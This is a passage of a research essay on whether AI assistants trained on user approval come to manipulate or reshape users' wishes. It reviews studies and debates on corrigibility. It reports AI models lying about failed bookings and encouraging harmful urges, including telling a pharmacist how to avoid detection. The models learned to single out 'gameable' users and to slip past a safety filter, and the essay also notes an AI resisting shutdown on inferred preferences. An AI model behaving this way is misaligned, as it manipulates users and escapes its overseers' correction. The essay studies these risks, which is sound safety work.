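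The conviction was not very strong, though. In every group, about two-thirds of the participants preferred a dollar to a book, even though the books' average price was above seven dollars. People in the promotion groups were also no more confident than the others that the book would suit them, and no more likely to expect to read it within a month. Participants probably wanted a good read, had no settled view about most of the titles, and adopted the chatbot's view. The chatbot probably did not change which genres they liked.

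### Did these conversations change what people want?

As in the experiment on X, people's policy ratings may have moved because their beliefs changed while their wishes stayed the same. The size of the effect was strongly linked to the number of factual claims, so this is a likely explanation for much of the change.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults for about seven minutes about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The 14,779 participants could then sign with their own names and email addresses. Persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral conversation.

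Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. So the AI seems to have gained signatures largely by getting sympathisers to act on a wish they already had. It did this best when it combined several techniques, such as helping people plan the next step or asking for small commitments first. Of eight strategies, giving information about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes and the worst for gaining signatures.

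The researchers found no correlation between a method's effect on attitudes and its effect on signatures. This null result is weak evidence because they compared only 15 combinations of model and method in one experiment and eight strategies in the other. With 15 points, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one from about −0.5 to +0.5. The finding about existing supporters does not depend on this result. For an AI scored on signatures or sales, looking for people who already half want something may take less effort than creating the want.

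The models in all these experiments were also instructed to persuade people towards goals the researchers had picked. The results therefore bear on whether a chatbot can influence people, but leave open whether aiming to satisfy their wishes gives it an incentive to do so. No one instructs an ordinary assistant to make its user easier to please, and whether training on users' approval has a similar effect to such an instruction is a separate question.

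### A month with a friendly chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring what people want, and its chatbot had no instructions to persuade. About 2,000 British adults talked to a version of the model Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship, and randomly assigned each participant one version. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings and showed interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal and distant.

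At the start and end of the month, participants rated how much they wanted to seek AI companionship in the future on a 100-point scale. After adjusting for their first ratings, those with a warm version finished 5.8 points higher than those with a cold one (95% interval 3.2 to 8.5). Meanwhile, the warm versions became less enjoyable. Participants found them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting becoming separate from liking, a pattern known from research on addiction. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more over the month while liking it less. They estimate that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one would add one person to that group.

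Among about 1,500 other people who talked to the AI only once, the warm version had no detectable effect on how much they wanted AI companionship a month later. Changing that wish apparently takes repeated contact, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to have one conversation or a month of conversations.

The 5.8 points are the difference between the warm and cold versions. Some of that difference could come from the cold versions putting people off, and checking this would require a no-AI baseline. The final survey took place as the conversations ended, so the wish might have faded soon afterwards.

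A desire for AI companionship is the kind of wish we would expect if the objection to present wishes is right, because an AI can easily supply companionship. Whether the AI gains from creating this desire depends on how satisfaction is measured. The warm versions had their largest lead in the first conversation, before they had changed anyone, and would have scored at least as well if people's wishes had stayed fixed. So the new wish would be a side effect for a system judged by ratings of each conversation, but it could be the main source of gain for one judged by how often people come back.

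Companies that sell companion apps have reason to want users to come back. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user on six popular apps and say goodbye 1,200 times. In 37% of cases, the app replied with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something she would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these replies produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye. But people stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the replies made them more inclined to abandon the app. The tactics changed what people did for a few minutes and, if anything, reduced their wish to use the app again. As with clickbait, they would still count as a success for a system optimized only for the next few minutes.

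Observations over longer periods are harder to interpret. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later, by which time 108 of the 439 had stopped using it. Those who had used it most intensively at first used it more for companionship a year later, even after adjusting for how much they had initially used it for companionship. The service may have made them want artificial company more, or something else, such as failing friendships, may have led them both to use it heavily at first and to turn to it for company later.

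Signs of a lasting habit are weaker in randomized experiments. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 65 people in each group answered a survey. In the chatbot group, 14 had gone back to the chatbot, while 40 in the other group had gone back to the word games. Word games are a demanding comparison because many people play them every day for years, but if the companion reliably made people crave it, more of them should have gone back. In another trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), people who spent longer with a chatbot each day were slightly more emotionally dependent on it. The randomly assigned features, the type of voice and the kind of conversation, had no significant effect on dependence in the same week-by-week analysis,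 so it is possible that dependent people simply chat for longer.

### Why a brief change can be enough

The follow-up results don't rule out a chatbot reshaping people's wishes and then satisfying them, even if most of its influence is gone within a month. This conclusion isn't in any of the studies, but it follows from combining their results with the model of Bob and the conspiracy videos. Under a moment-by-moment target, an altered wish has to last only until the person acts on it and gets what she now wants, and its satisfaction still counts after the wish has faded. Readers picked the promoted book within minutes of hearing it praised, and donors gave their money before the session ended.

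The earlier arithmetic can be adapted to a change that wears off. Suppose that each time the AI converts Bob, he remains a conspiracy theorist for k steps and then returns to his natural state, whatever the AI does. Converting him costs one push that he rates at −100 and earns k pushes that he rates at +100, while inaction would have earned 10 at every step. The cycle is worthwhile if

−100 + 100k > 10(k + 1),

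or k > 110/90, which is about 1.2. Two steps as a convert are enough, and the AI can start again each time he recovers. The cost may be lower still for a chatbot, because people don't seem to mind the process. Participants in the donation experiment found the AI more enjoyable to talk to than the fundraisers, and book readers were more satisfied with the chatbots than with the search page. If Bob rated the first push at 0 instead of −100, a single step as a convert would be enough.

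Under the other targets, the AI is rewarded for a brief change only if it coincides with the moment when a person's starting wishes are recorded, when she gives her final verdict, or when the AI estimates her considered wishes. Otherwise the change has to last. The policy experiments suggest that a conversation ten months before a final verdict would still shift it by about 2 points, and one the evening before by about 13.

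A change in someone's wishes does her much less harm if it fades, because she loses some money and some evenings rather than an ambition. But the system still has an incentive to change her wishes again next week.

An AI that talks to her every week could also renew the effect before it fades. Suppose a conversation moves someone 13 points, 40% of any shift survives for a month, and each new conversation works as well as the first. With one conversation a month, the shift just after each one would build up to

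13 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 22 points,

and would never drop below about 9 in between. The doubtful assumption is that each conversation works as well as the first. People might run out of room to move, hear the same arguments again or become wary. Hackenburg and colleagues call for experiments on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect, and Salvi and colleagues expect that repetition could bring either more trust or more scepticism.

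People show some signs of resistance. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that changes of position became rarer as long conversations with a chatbot went on, with few after the twentieth turn. That could mean people grew more resistant, or only that they had finished thinking about the question. *When AI Persuades* (2026) found that repeated exposure to deliberately misleading AI explanations gradually reduced people's trust. Trust fell only slightly, though, and a run of honest explanations restored it. An assistant that usually gives sound help and occasionally steers its user might therefore never meet much resistance.

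A direct test would follow people through repeated conversations on one subject. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data that other researchers can use for this, from 770 Italians who each discussed a single topic, such as climate change, with the same model once a week for four weeks. Every participant talked to a model, so there is no control group to show how opinions would have changed anyway. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations. Those who grew tired of arguing with a chatbot had probably dropped out, and they are the people most likely to have shown clear resistance.

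## Does training on users' approval produce systems that reshape wishes?

Even without instructions to persuade, an assistant could learn to influence people if influence earns it better ratings. Developers usually finish training a language model by scoring its replies and adjusting it to make high-scoring replies more likely. The scores have mostly come from paid raters, or from a second model that predicts what such raters prefer. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's replies are a cheaper source. These ratings record what a user approves of at that moment, so training on them comes close to making the user's approval at each moment the model's target.

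The best-known side effect of training on users' approval is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users because they reward it. Sycophancy need not reshape anyone's wishes. A man who wants to hear that his novel is brilliant can be told so and still want the same things afterward. A separate question is whether the same training also produces systems that change users' wishes and then gain approval by satisfying the new ones.

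### An experiment with simulated approval

An early demonstration comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and repeated the following loop:

1. The model talks to simulated users, whose opening situations another language model had written (about 130,000 in all).
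2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers average the ratings over each conversation. They treat the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, so a batch of 160 gives ten of each.
4. They adjust the model so that replies like those in the top group become more likely and replies like those in the bottom group less likely.
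5. The adjusted model goes back to the start and talks to more simulated users.

No step tells the model to manipulate anyone. The researchers repeated the loop until the ratings stopped rising, and did this in four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What the model learned to do | What happens to the user's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | A request for a ticket, when the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or cast doubt on the plan | Nothing, if it lies; the doubts may weaken the wish to go |
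| Therapy talk | A strong urge to gamble, drink, steal or the like | Encourage the urge | It feeds a wish the user already has |
| Politics | A question that gives away the user's opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views | It feeds a view the user already has |
| Advice | Uncertainty about whether to try something risky | Leave out the drawbacks | An undecided user moves towards trying it |

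The original model had seldom done anything harmful, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme with further training. In one therapy conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her how to avoid detection. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in three models from another family, Gemma-2, with up to 27 billion parameters.

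### Which settings involve changing a wish?

A model that lies about booking a ticket exploits the user's inability to see that the booking tool failed. The user gives a good rating for a ticket that doesn't exist. The lie doesn't reshape the user's wishes, because they wanted a ticket before the conversation and still want one afterwards.

In the therapy and politics conversations, the user already has the wish or opinion, and the model agrees with it. Each conversation ends after one reply, too soon for the model to gain by changing a wish. Encouragement might well strengthen a real gambler's urge over several months, but the experiment did not follow anyone for that long. The encouraging reply would have earned the same rating if the urge had not changed.

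In the advice setting, by contrast, the model can raise its score solely by influencing what a person decides to do. In one opening situation, someone stressed by work asks whether online bingo is a safe way to relax. After the model replies, another language model estimates how likely the person is to play, and the simulation uses that probability to decide at random whether they do. People who play have a good time, which can lead them to rate the next reply more highly. A first reply that makes an undecided person more likely to play can therefore raise the score of the whole conversation.

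Even here, people's wishes may not have changed much. The model mostly persuaded people by leaving out the drawbacks. Someone who hears nothing about the risks of bingo may still want a safe way to relax and wrongly believe they have found one. The researchers also wrote the rule that makes the harmful choice pleasant and makes that pleasure raise ratings, and they call this set-up unrealistic. As in the simulated recommender whose users had some tastes that were easier to serve, training led the system to a payoff that the designers had built in.

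One of the tactics in the booking setting deserves more attention than the lie. After the tool failed, the model sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. A user who gives up the trip has nothing left to complain about. This is the logic of the original objection: the old wish is impossible to satisfy, and the new one, to stay at home, costs nothing. (It too works at least partly through beliefs, in this case about the weather.)

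Williams and colleagues call what they found "feedback gaming" and do not claim to have shown deep changes in what people want. They considered "feedback tampering", which Everitt and colleagues had used for manipulating users into giving better ratings, but rejected it because it seemed to fit deeper and more lasting influence, such as changes in preferences or values.

### Singling out the people it works on

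Many people with a gambling problem would give a bad rating to a therapist who encouraged them to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore trained a model on simulated therapy conversations with two kinds of user. The "gameable" users rewarded encouragement of their worst urges, and the others rewarded sound advice. Each user had a short profile, like the memory some chatbots keep, that described them as either easily led or independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

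A small calculation with invented ratings shows why so few are enough. Suppose a gameable user rates encouragement at 9 and sound advice at 5, while everyone else rates encouragement at 2 and sound advice at 7. With 2% of users gameable, the average ratings are

sound advice for everyone: 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 7 = 6.96

encouragement for everyone: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14

encouragement for gameable users only: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 7 = 7.04.

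A system that tells gameable users apart from the rest gets the best score, however rare those users are. But it scores only 0.08 points higher than one that gives everyone sound advice, so a developer watching average satisfaction would hardly notice the change.

The model learned the harmful behaviour even when profiles didn't describe users as gullible. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the profiles differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model picked up the behaviour faster than it had from descriptions of character, perhaps because the word "gullible" had prompted it to be careful. In another version, all users opened with identical messages, and the model could tell them apart only by how they answered. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others, so some people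 who would have preferred sound advice also received harmful replies.

When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. That reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at an answer, but the finding does mean that asking the model for its reasons would be a poor way to learn what training had done.

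### Two attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language had barely detected the problem before this change. The models' results on those tests improved after it, so a developer relying on them would have concluded that the fix had worked.

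The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one that used a written set of principles and one that treated vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best, and in the booking setting it backfired. The model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter missed this subtler steering, even though they had told it that users couldn't see the failed tool and that hiding errors counted as deception.

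In therapy talk and politics, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. Penalising the most blatant influence can therefore leave the incentive in place and make the behaviour harder to see. It is uncertain how general this result is, because the judge was a small model by today's standards and a better one might miss less.

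### How much a simulated user can show

The experiment shows that ordinary training on approval can teach a model these strategies when they raise its ratings. We can't infer from it how often real people would reward them, because Williams and colleagues chose situations in which manipulation would score well and used a language model to supply every rating. They argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real users would reward such replies, but nobody knows how large that minority is.

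Simulated users may also be easier to lead than real people. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared conversations with human and simulated users and found that the simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they were talking to, while the humans were less sycophantic than the models. The simulated users were highly agreeable from their first reply and became more so, whereas the humans changed only slightly. If the simulated users in the 2024 experiment were similar, real people would have pushed back more often and training would have had less to reinforce.

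On the other side, Williams and colleagues cite concurrent research with human evaluators, in which Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can lead models to convince people that wrong answers are right. The finding concerns beliefs about facts and code, not wishes, but it shows that the pressure to influence raters exists when the raters are real people.

The experiment provides the least evidence about slow change. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and produced no more harm than with one or two. They blame their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. That is still a prediction, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly on much stronger models. Related research has moved on to models that compete for attention. One such paper, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025),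 describes training with simulated users as increasingly promising. If developers adopt this kind of training widely, how realistic the simulated users are will matter for products as well as for experiments.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI unintentionally ran something close to this experiment on the public. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

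The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies, and that the model's memory of past conversations sometimes makes sycophancy worse. In an earlier statement, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

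Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who were examining the model rather than seeking its help, thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It therefore relied on a test of users' present wishes to approve an update that it withdrew within days.

The episode is weaker evidence about reshaping than it looks. OpenAI had changed several things at once, calls its explanation an early assessment, and published no measurements of how much the ratings contributed. Most of the behavior it describes is sycophancy like that in the therapy-talk setting, where the model endorses a feeling the user already has. The model also urged impulsive actions, which is closer to the advice setting, but OpenAI doesn't report whether any users acted on this or came to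 want anything new.

### What agreement does to people's judgement

An assistant that only agrees with people may still change them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a chatbot that endorsed what they had done about as often as leading commercial models do, and the others talked to one inclined to disapprove.

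People who had talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, an increase of 25%. They were also about half a point, or 10%, less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. The effects there were larger, with willingness to make amends falling by 28% in one and 21% in the other. Whether participants believed the reply came from an AI or a person made no significant difference to these effects.

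Willingness to apologise is closer to a wish than an opinion about a policy is. If a woman half wants to make up with her sister, and wants to less after talking to the chatbot, she has changed in a way that matters to her. But the experiments had no neutral comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore have arisen because the disapproving chatbot made people more willing to apologise, rather than because the endorsing one made them less willing.

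Participants preferred the version that endorsed them. In the live conversations, they rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. The researchers did not track who returned, but the 13% figure still suggests why training on approval would favour such replies.

However, users' approval probably does not depend on this change. People generally like to hear that they were right, and would presumably have rated the endorsing chatbot just as highly if their willingness to apologise had not changed. On that reading, the shift is a side effect of flattery. It could itself increase approval if people who feel more in the right are more pleased by the next endorsement. Cheng and colleagues measured a single conversation, but a study of repeated conversations could test this.

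### What people approved of in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used data from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had language models classify the conversations and summarise the patterns. They looked for three ways a conversation could make someone less able to live by their own values: it could distort their picture of reality, replace their value judgements with the AI's, or have the AI take over decisions and actions that ought to express their values.

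Severe potential for such harm was rare. It was most common for distorted pictures of reality, at 0.076% of conversations. The other two were less common, but each was above 0.01%. If there were 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for one of the three, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

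"Potential" means that the conversation had features that could lead to harm. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions out of line with the user's values in 0.018%. They found no such signs for value judgements, the category nearest to reshaped wishes, in the December sample. They warn that this is weak evidence of safety, because they examined one conversation at a time and a person whose values have shifted may never notice or mention it.

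The conversations with at least moderate potential to distort value judgements partly resemble the advice setting. People asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. The AI called the partner toxic or told the user to leave, and some users appear to have ended relationships on that basis. Somebody who was unsure whether she wanted to stay may have ended the conversation wanting to leave. But users nearly always asked for the AI's judgement, and the pattern mostly stayed stable during a conversation instead of escalating. The AI could still have helped users work out their own judgement.

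To see whether people approve of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated over about a year. Conversations with at least moderate potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, as did those in which a user had visibly adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average for conversations with signs that value judgements or actions had actually been distorted.

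The signs of distorted values and actions often included regret, so it is unsurprising that users who showed them were dissatisfied. Users who had taken on a false belief mostly still held it and were pleased. People seem to disapprove when they notice and resent a model's influence, but approve when they don't recognise it. If so, training on their approval would make a model less likely to steer people clumsily and more likely to steer them in ways that leave them content.

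The ratings are not enough to establish whether training on users' approval produces systems that reshape wishes. They cover whole conversations, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. Potential distortion also became more common in this set over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. Two new Claude models had appeared shortly before, but the increase over the year was gradual, and the researchers could not separate the models' effect from changes in who left ratings and what they were willing to disclose.

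### Do developers' countermeasures work?

Developers can reply that nobody trains a leading model only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says it rewards correctness, helpfulness, safety and adherence to its published rules for model behaviour, as well as whether users like the replies. Sharma and colleagues note that training now often uses artificial examples written to match a company's stated principles. The GPT-4o episode gives this reply some support, since OpenAI says the trouble came when the other signals counted for less.

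After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to change core training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy. Neither of the company's two accounts gives figures for how much less sycophantic later models became. Cheng and colleagues found that eleven commercial and open models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In disputes where an online community had judged the writer in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. But these models were of the GPT-4o generation, and developers have replaced them several times since.

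Sharma and colleagues measured a training signal more directly. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out replies that would take over a user's judgement, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each. A preference model, which developers use to score replies in training, then picked the reply it rated highest. It had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. If it rewarded taking over people's judgement, such replies should have become more common among its picks as it had more to choose from, and if it penalised them they should have become rarer. Their frequency changed little. The scorer did not show the strong preference for them that users' own ratings would suggest, so broader training seems to remove much of the pressure. But it did not discourage them much either, and would leave whatever tendency the model already had.

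Evidence on newer models without special training suggests that the problem is limited. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that leading models' rates of manipulation vary widely with the scenario, and that the highest rates occur only when instructions explicitly permit manipulation. The ranking of models from most to least manipulative also changed from task to task, which suggests that a good result on one task does little to predict the result on another.

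Personalisation could bring the pressure back. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will score it, so it can learn only tactics that work on raters in general. With feedback from its own users, it can learn what works on each kind of person. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that developers should train models on individual preferences, because the average of everyone's preferences suits almost nobody. Gârbacea accepts that this creates a risk of psychological manipulation but considers the risk manageable if the same safety limits apply to every user. The 2024 experiment suggests that it would be hard to check whether a model keeps to such limits, because a model that behaves well with 98% of users passes most tests that do not include the other 2%.

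## Does deferring to present wishes protect against manipulation?

A defender of present wishes can answer that people don't want to be manipulated. When Alice asks her AI assistant to help with her diet, one of her present wishes is that it not manipulate her, even if she never says so. If the assistant soothes her worries about her health to earn better ratings, it fails to serve her. On this view, the recommenders and chatbots that went wrong did so because their makers measured wishes badly. A thumbs-up records that a user liked a reply, but not whether she would have hated how it influenced her if she had noticed it.

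Alice can also protect herself without a theory of manipulation. She can turn down a takeaway she doesn't want, tell the assistant to stop suggesting takeaways, and cancel the service if it carries on.

The defender can add that every other target lets someone else decide which of Alice's wishes count. When Alice, in Carroll and colleagues' example, asks for fast food after all, an assistant that holds her to her original request, or to what she would supposedly want after reflection, has to overrule what she is saying now. An assistant permitted to do that might hide the burger menu or exaggerate the dangers of salt for her own good. In *As Judged by Themselves*, the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) say that treating a chooser's own judgement as authoritative can show respect for people and can also promote their welfare, insofar as they are uniquely placed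 to know what makes them better off. Hayek based his case for liberty on a similar doubt about other people's knowledge.

### How the wish enters the score

Whether Alice's wish not to be manipulated protects her depends on how the assistant takes it into account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she rates an evening of honest help with her diet at 6. The assistant could instead spend one evening soothing her out of her health worries. She rates that evening at −40 if she recognises what it is doing and at 4 if she doesn't. Either way the soothing works, and she rates every later evening of guilt-free takeaway at 10.

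Under the moment-by-moment target, the assistant adds up these ratings over H evenings. Honest help scores 6H.

| Alice's reaction | Total score for soothing her | Evenings needed for soothing to win |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises it at once, then stops minding | −40 + 10(H − 1) | 13 |
| Has a one in ten chance of recognising it, then stops minding | −0.4 + 10(H − 1) | 3 |
| Recognises it and objects every evening | −40H | Never |

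In the top row, her wish not to be manipulated delays the manipulation but doesn't prevent it, because she objects only once. The wish protects her lastingly only if she still holds it under the assistant's influence and keeps noticing the manipulation.

The assistant could instead predict, before each action, what Alice, as she is now, would say if she knew what it was about to do and why. It would compare −40 with 6 and choose honest help, however many evenings lay ahead. As in the design by Everitt and colleagues, the later ratings of 10 would not count. A defender of present wishes should therefore reject the moment-by-moment sum and ask for an assistant that judges each act by what Alice wants at the time.

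### Christiano's correctable assistant

The best-known proposal along these lines comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in *Corrigibility* (2017). He wants AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they help him find and correct his mistakes in building them, keep him informed, help him clarify his preferences and leave him in effective control. He suggests building an "act-based" agent, which considers people's short-term preferences, including their preference that it be corrigible.

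An agent that serves its overseer's present wishes turns off when the overseer presses the off button, because the overseer prefers it to. Other researchers had argued that almost any AI with a goal would resist changes to that goal, since a changed AI would no longer pursue it. Christiano replies that people also have preferences about whether the AI's goal is changed, and an agent that serves their preferences will not protect its goal against them. For example, if Alice wants her doctor to rewrite her assistant's diet plan, the assistant will not defend the plan.

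If people are on average unhappy with how correctable the agent is, it must have misjudged what they want. Christiano thinks it could avoid this mistake without knowing them very well. An agent can predict that people don't want it to lie to them long before it can predict their taste in music. If it is considering an action precisely because the action is manipulative, it should easily predict that the overseer would object. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that this only seems easy to humans. Christiano answered that working out whether a plan misleads somebody is easier than inventing a deceptive plan. He also expects more capable systems to predict such objections better.

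This would protect Alice from an assistant that drafted a plan to talk her out of her diet. But training on approval can produce manipulation that nothing in the system labels as manipulation. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval almost always justified their harmful replies as good for the user. An assistant that soothes Alice because soothing has earned good ratings might correctly predict that she wouldn't mind some reassurance. It would need to predict whether she would mind reassurance that will make her give up her diet. Christiano sets aside the predictor's reliability and grants that a system that has learned to be corrigible could fail here. His most plausible remedy is adversarial training, which exposes a system to cases likely to make it fail.

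He also argues that small errors will tend to shrink. An agent that knows people's preferences only roughly still knows that they want it to learn those preferences better, so it will help people improve it and will build successors that come closer to what they want. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than crossing a balance beam. For example, if Alice's assistant reminds her about vegetables too often, she complains and it adjusts.

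The comparison assumes that the ravine stays where it is. If the assistant's errors also change Alice, her later complaints come from someone it has already changed. The assistant may then match her wishes more closely every month while she becomes less like the person who asked for help.

### What Alice says and what she would say on reflection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, challenged Christiano in a 2019 online discussion. Dai was concerned that users make mistakes, and that an AI that defers to those mistakes will serve a user's long-term goals worse than one that understands the goals and plans how to achieve them. The user may then lose out to rivals whose AI is less deferential.

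Christiano replied that by a short-term preference he meant something like "make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control", not an order to start a car company. Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier posts had described much narrower preferences, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. He objected that the term was vague enough for Christiano to rely on narrow preferences when arguing that an AI would be safe, and on broad ones when arguing that it would be competitive.

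In response, Christiano distinguished preferences as elicited from preferences on reflection. Alice's elicited preference is what she says when the assistant asks her, while her preference on reflection is roughly her considered wish. Christiano said that corrigibility concerns short-term preferences on reflection. "Short-term" means that the preference is about the AI's next action and the near future, however much thought lies behind it. He added that the narrow examples came from methods meant for one step in building an AI, not from the finished system. He accepted that his wording was confusing, and another participant counted six senses in which a preference could be short or long.

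Christiano had a good reason for preferring the reflective reading. A user often can't tell whether she is in control, so her wish to be in control can't be merely a wish to feel in control. Likewise, if Alice only wanted to feel that nobody was manipulating her, a skilled manipulator could fully satisfy that wish while manipulating her.

But this reading weakens her power to refuse. Corrigibility, as a 2015 paper introduced it, means that an AI cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. Dai noted that an AI serving his preferences on reflection might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that he would want it to keep running, and would then resist when he tried to switch it off. Christiano agreed that whether his agent is corrigible depends on what people would want on reflection, and that they might turn out not to want corrigibility. He expected a well-calibrated AI that reached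 this conclusion to be right on average. He still thought people might want to enforce corrigibility in every case, even where they would not prefer it on reflection, as a safeguard against error.

Suppose Alice is on a diet and says, "Order the burger." An assistant that serves her elicited preferences, meaning the ones she expresses, orders it, so it can't overrule her for her own good. But it would also order the burger if it had spent three months weakening her interest in the diet. An assistant that serves her preferences on reflection would ask what she would want if she understood that influence, which could expose the manipulation. However, this assistant might also refuse the order when she has simply changed her mind, and treat an instruction to stop as another mistake.

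Christiano can probably answer the charge of equivocation, since his reflective reading is consistent. The charge is a more serious problem for the simple defence of present wishes, which relies on elicited preferences for the power to refuse and on preferences on reflection for protection against hidden influence. That protection requires estimating what Alice would think if she knew more, which the defence was supposed to make unnecessary. An AI could combine the two by always obeying a spoken "stop" and using Alice's preferences on reflection only to rule out manipulative acts. This might work better than either alone, but it adds a rule that holds whatever Alice wishes.

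### The wish not to be manipulated can change

Alice's wish not to be manipulated, like her wish to live to eighty, is probably harder to change than a craving for chips. But the assistant can manipulate her without changing that wish if she stops seeing what it does as manipulation. She may at first find its talks about stress being worse than sugar rather pushy, then come to find them kind after a month. She may also tell it to stop explaining its suggestions because the explanations bore her.

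An assistant that tries to maximize the sum of her ratings benefits if she stops caring about her diet. One that judges each act by her current wishes doesn't benefit, which is a real advantage, but it can still weaken her commitment by accident. Suppose her commitment starts at 80 out of 100, and she would veto any conversation that she knew would lower it by more than 3 points. Twenty conversations that each lower it by 3 points would leave it at 20. She would have allowed each conversation, although in January she would have vetoed the whole series.

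The assistant could avoid this if it asked Alice about the whole series of conversations as well as the next one. Christiano allows for that, since he says his ranking of near-future events depends on their later consequences. But the assistant would have to forecast its own effect on Alice over many months. Researchers have barely begun to measure such effects in experiments, and an assistant that underestimated its effect wouldn't see anything to ask her about.

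Another participant in the debates about corrigibility raised a more extreme worry, that an agent might learn human preferences perfectly well but conclude that an accurate model of them would be much easier to build and maintain if everyone were addicted to some drug. In a milder version, Alice's assistant might encourage her to order the same dinner every night because it could then predict her order. Her wish not to be manipulated would prevent this only if the assistant gave it more weight than the gain in accuracy.

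### Refusing what she does not notice

Alice can refuse, correct or leave the assistant only if she notices that something is wrong. People in the persuasion experiments were poor at noticing even false claims, and an assistant can steer her without saying anything false. For example, it might mention the long preparation time of every healthy meal but describe the takeaways without comment. She would choose a dinner from the list and see nothing to object to.

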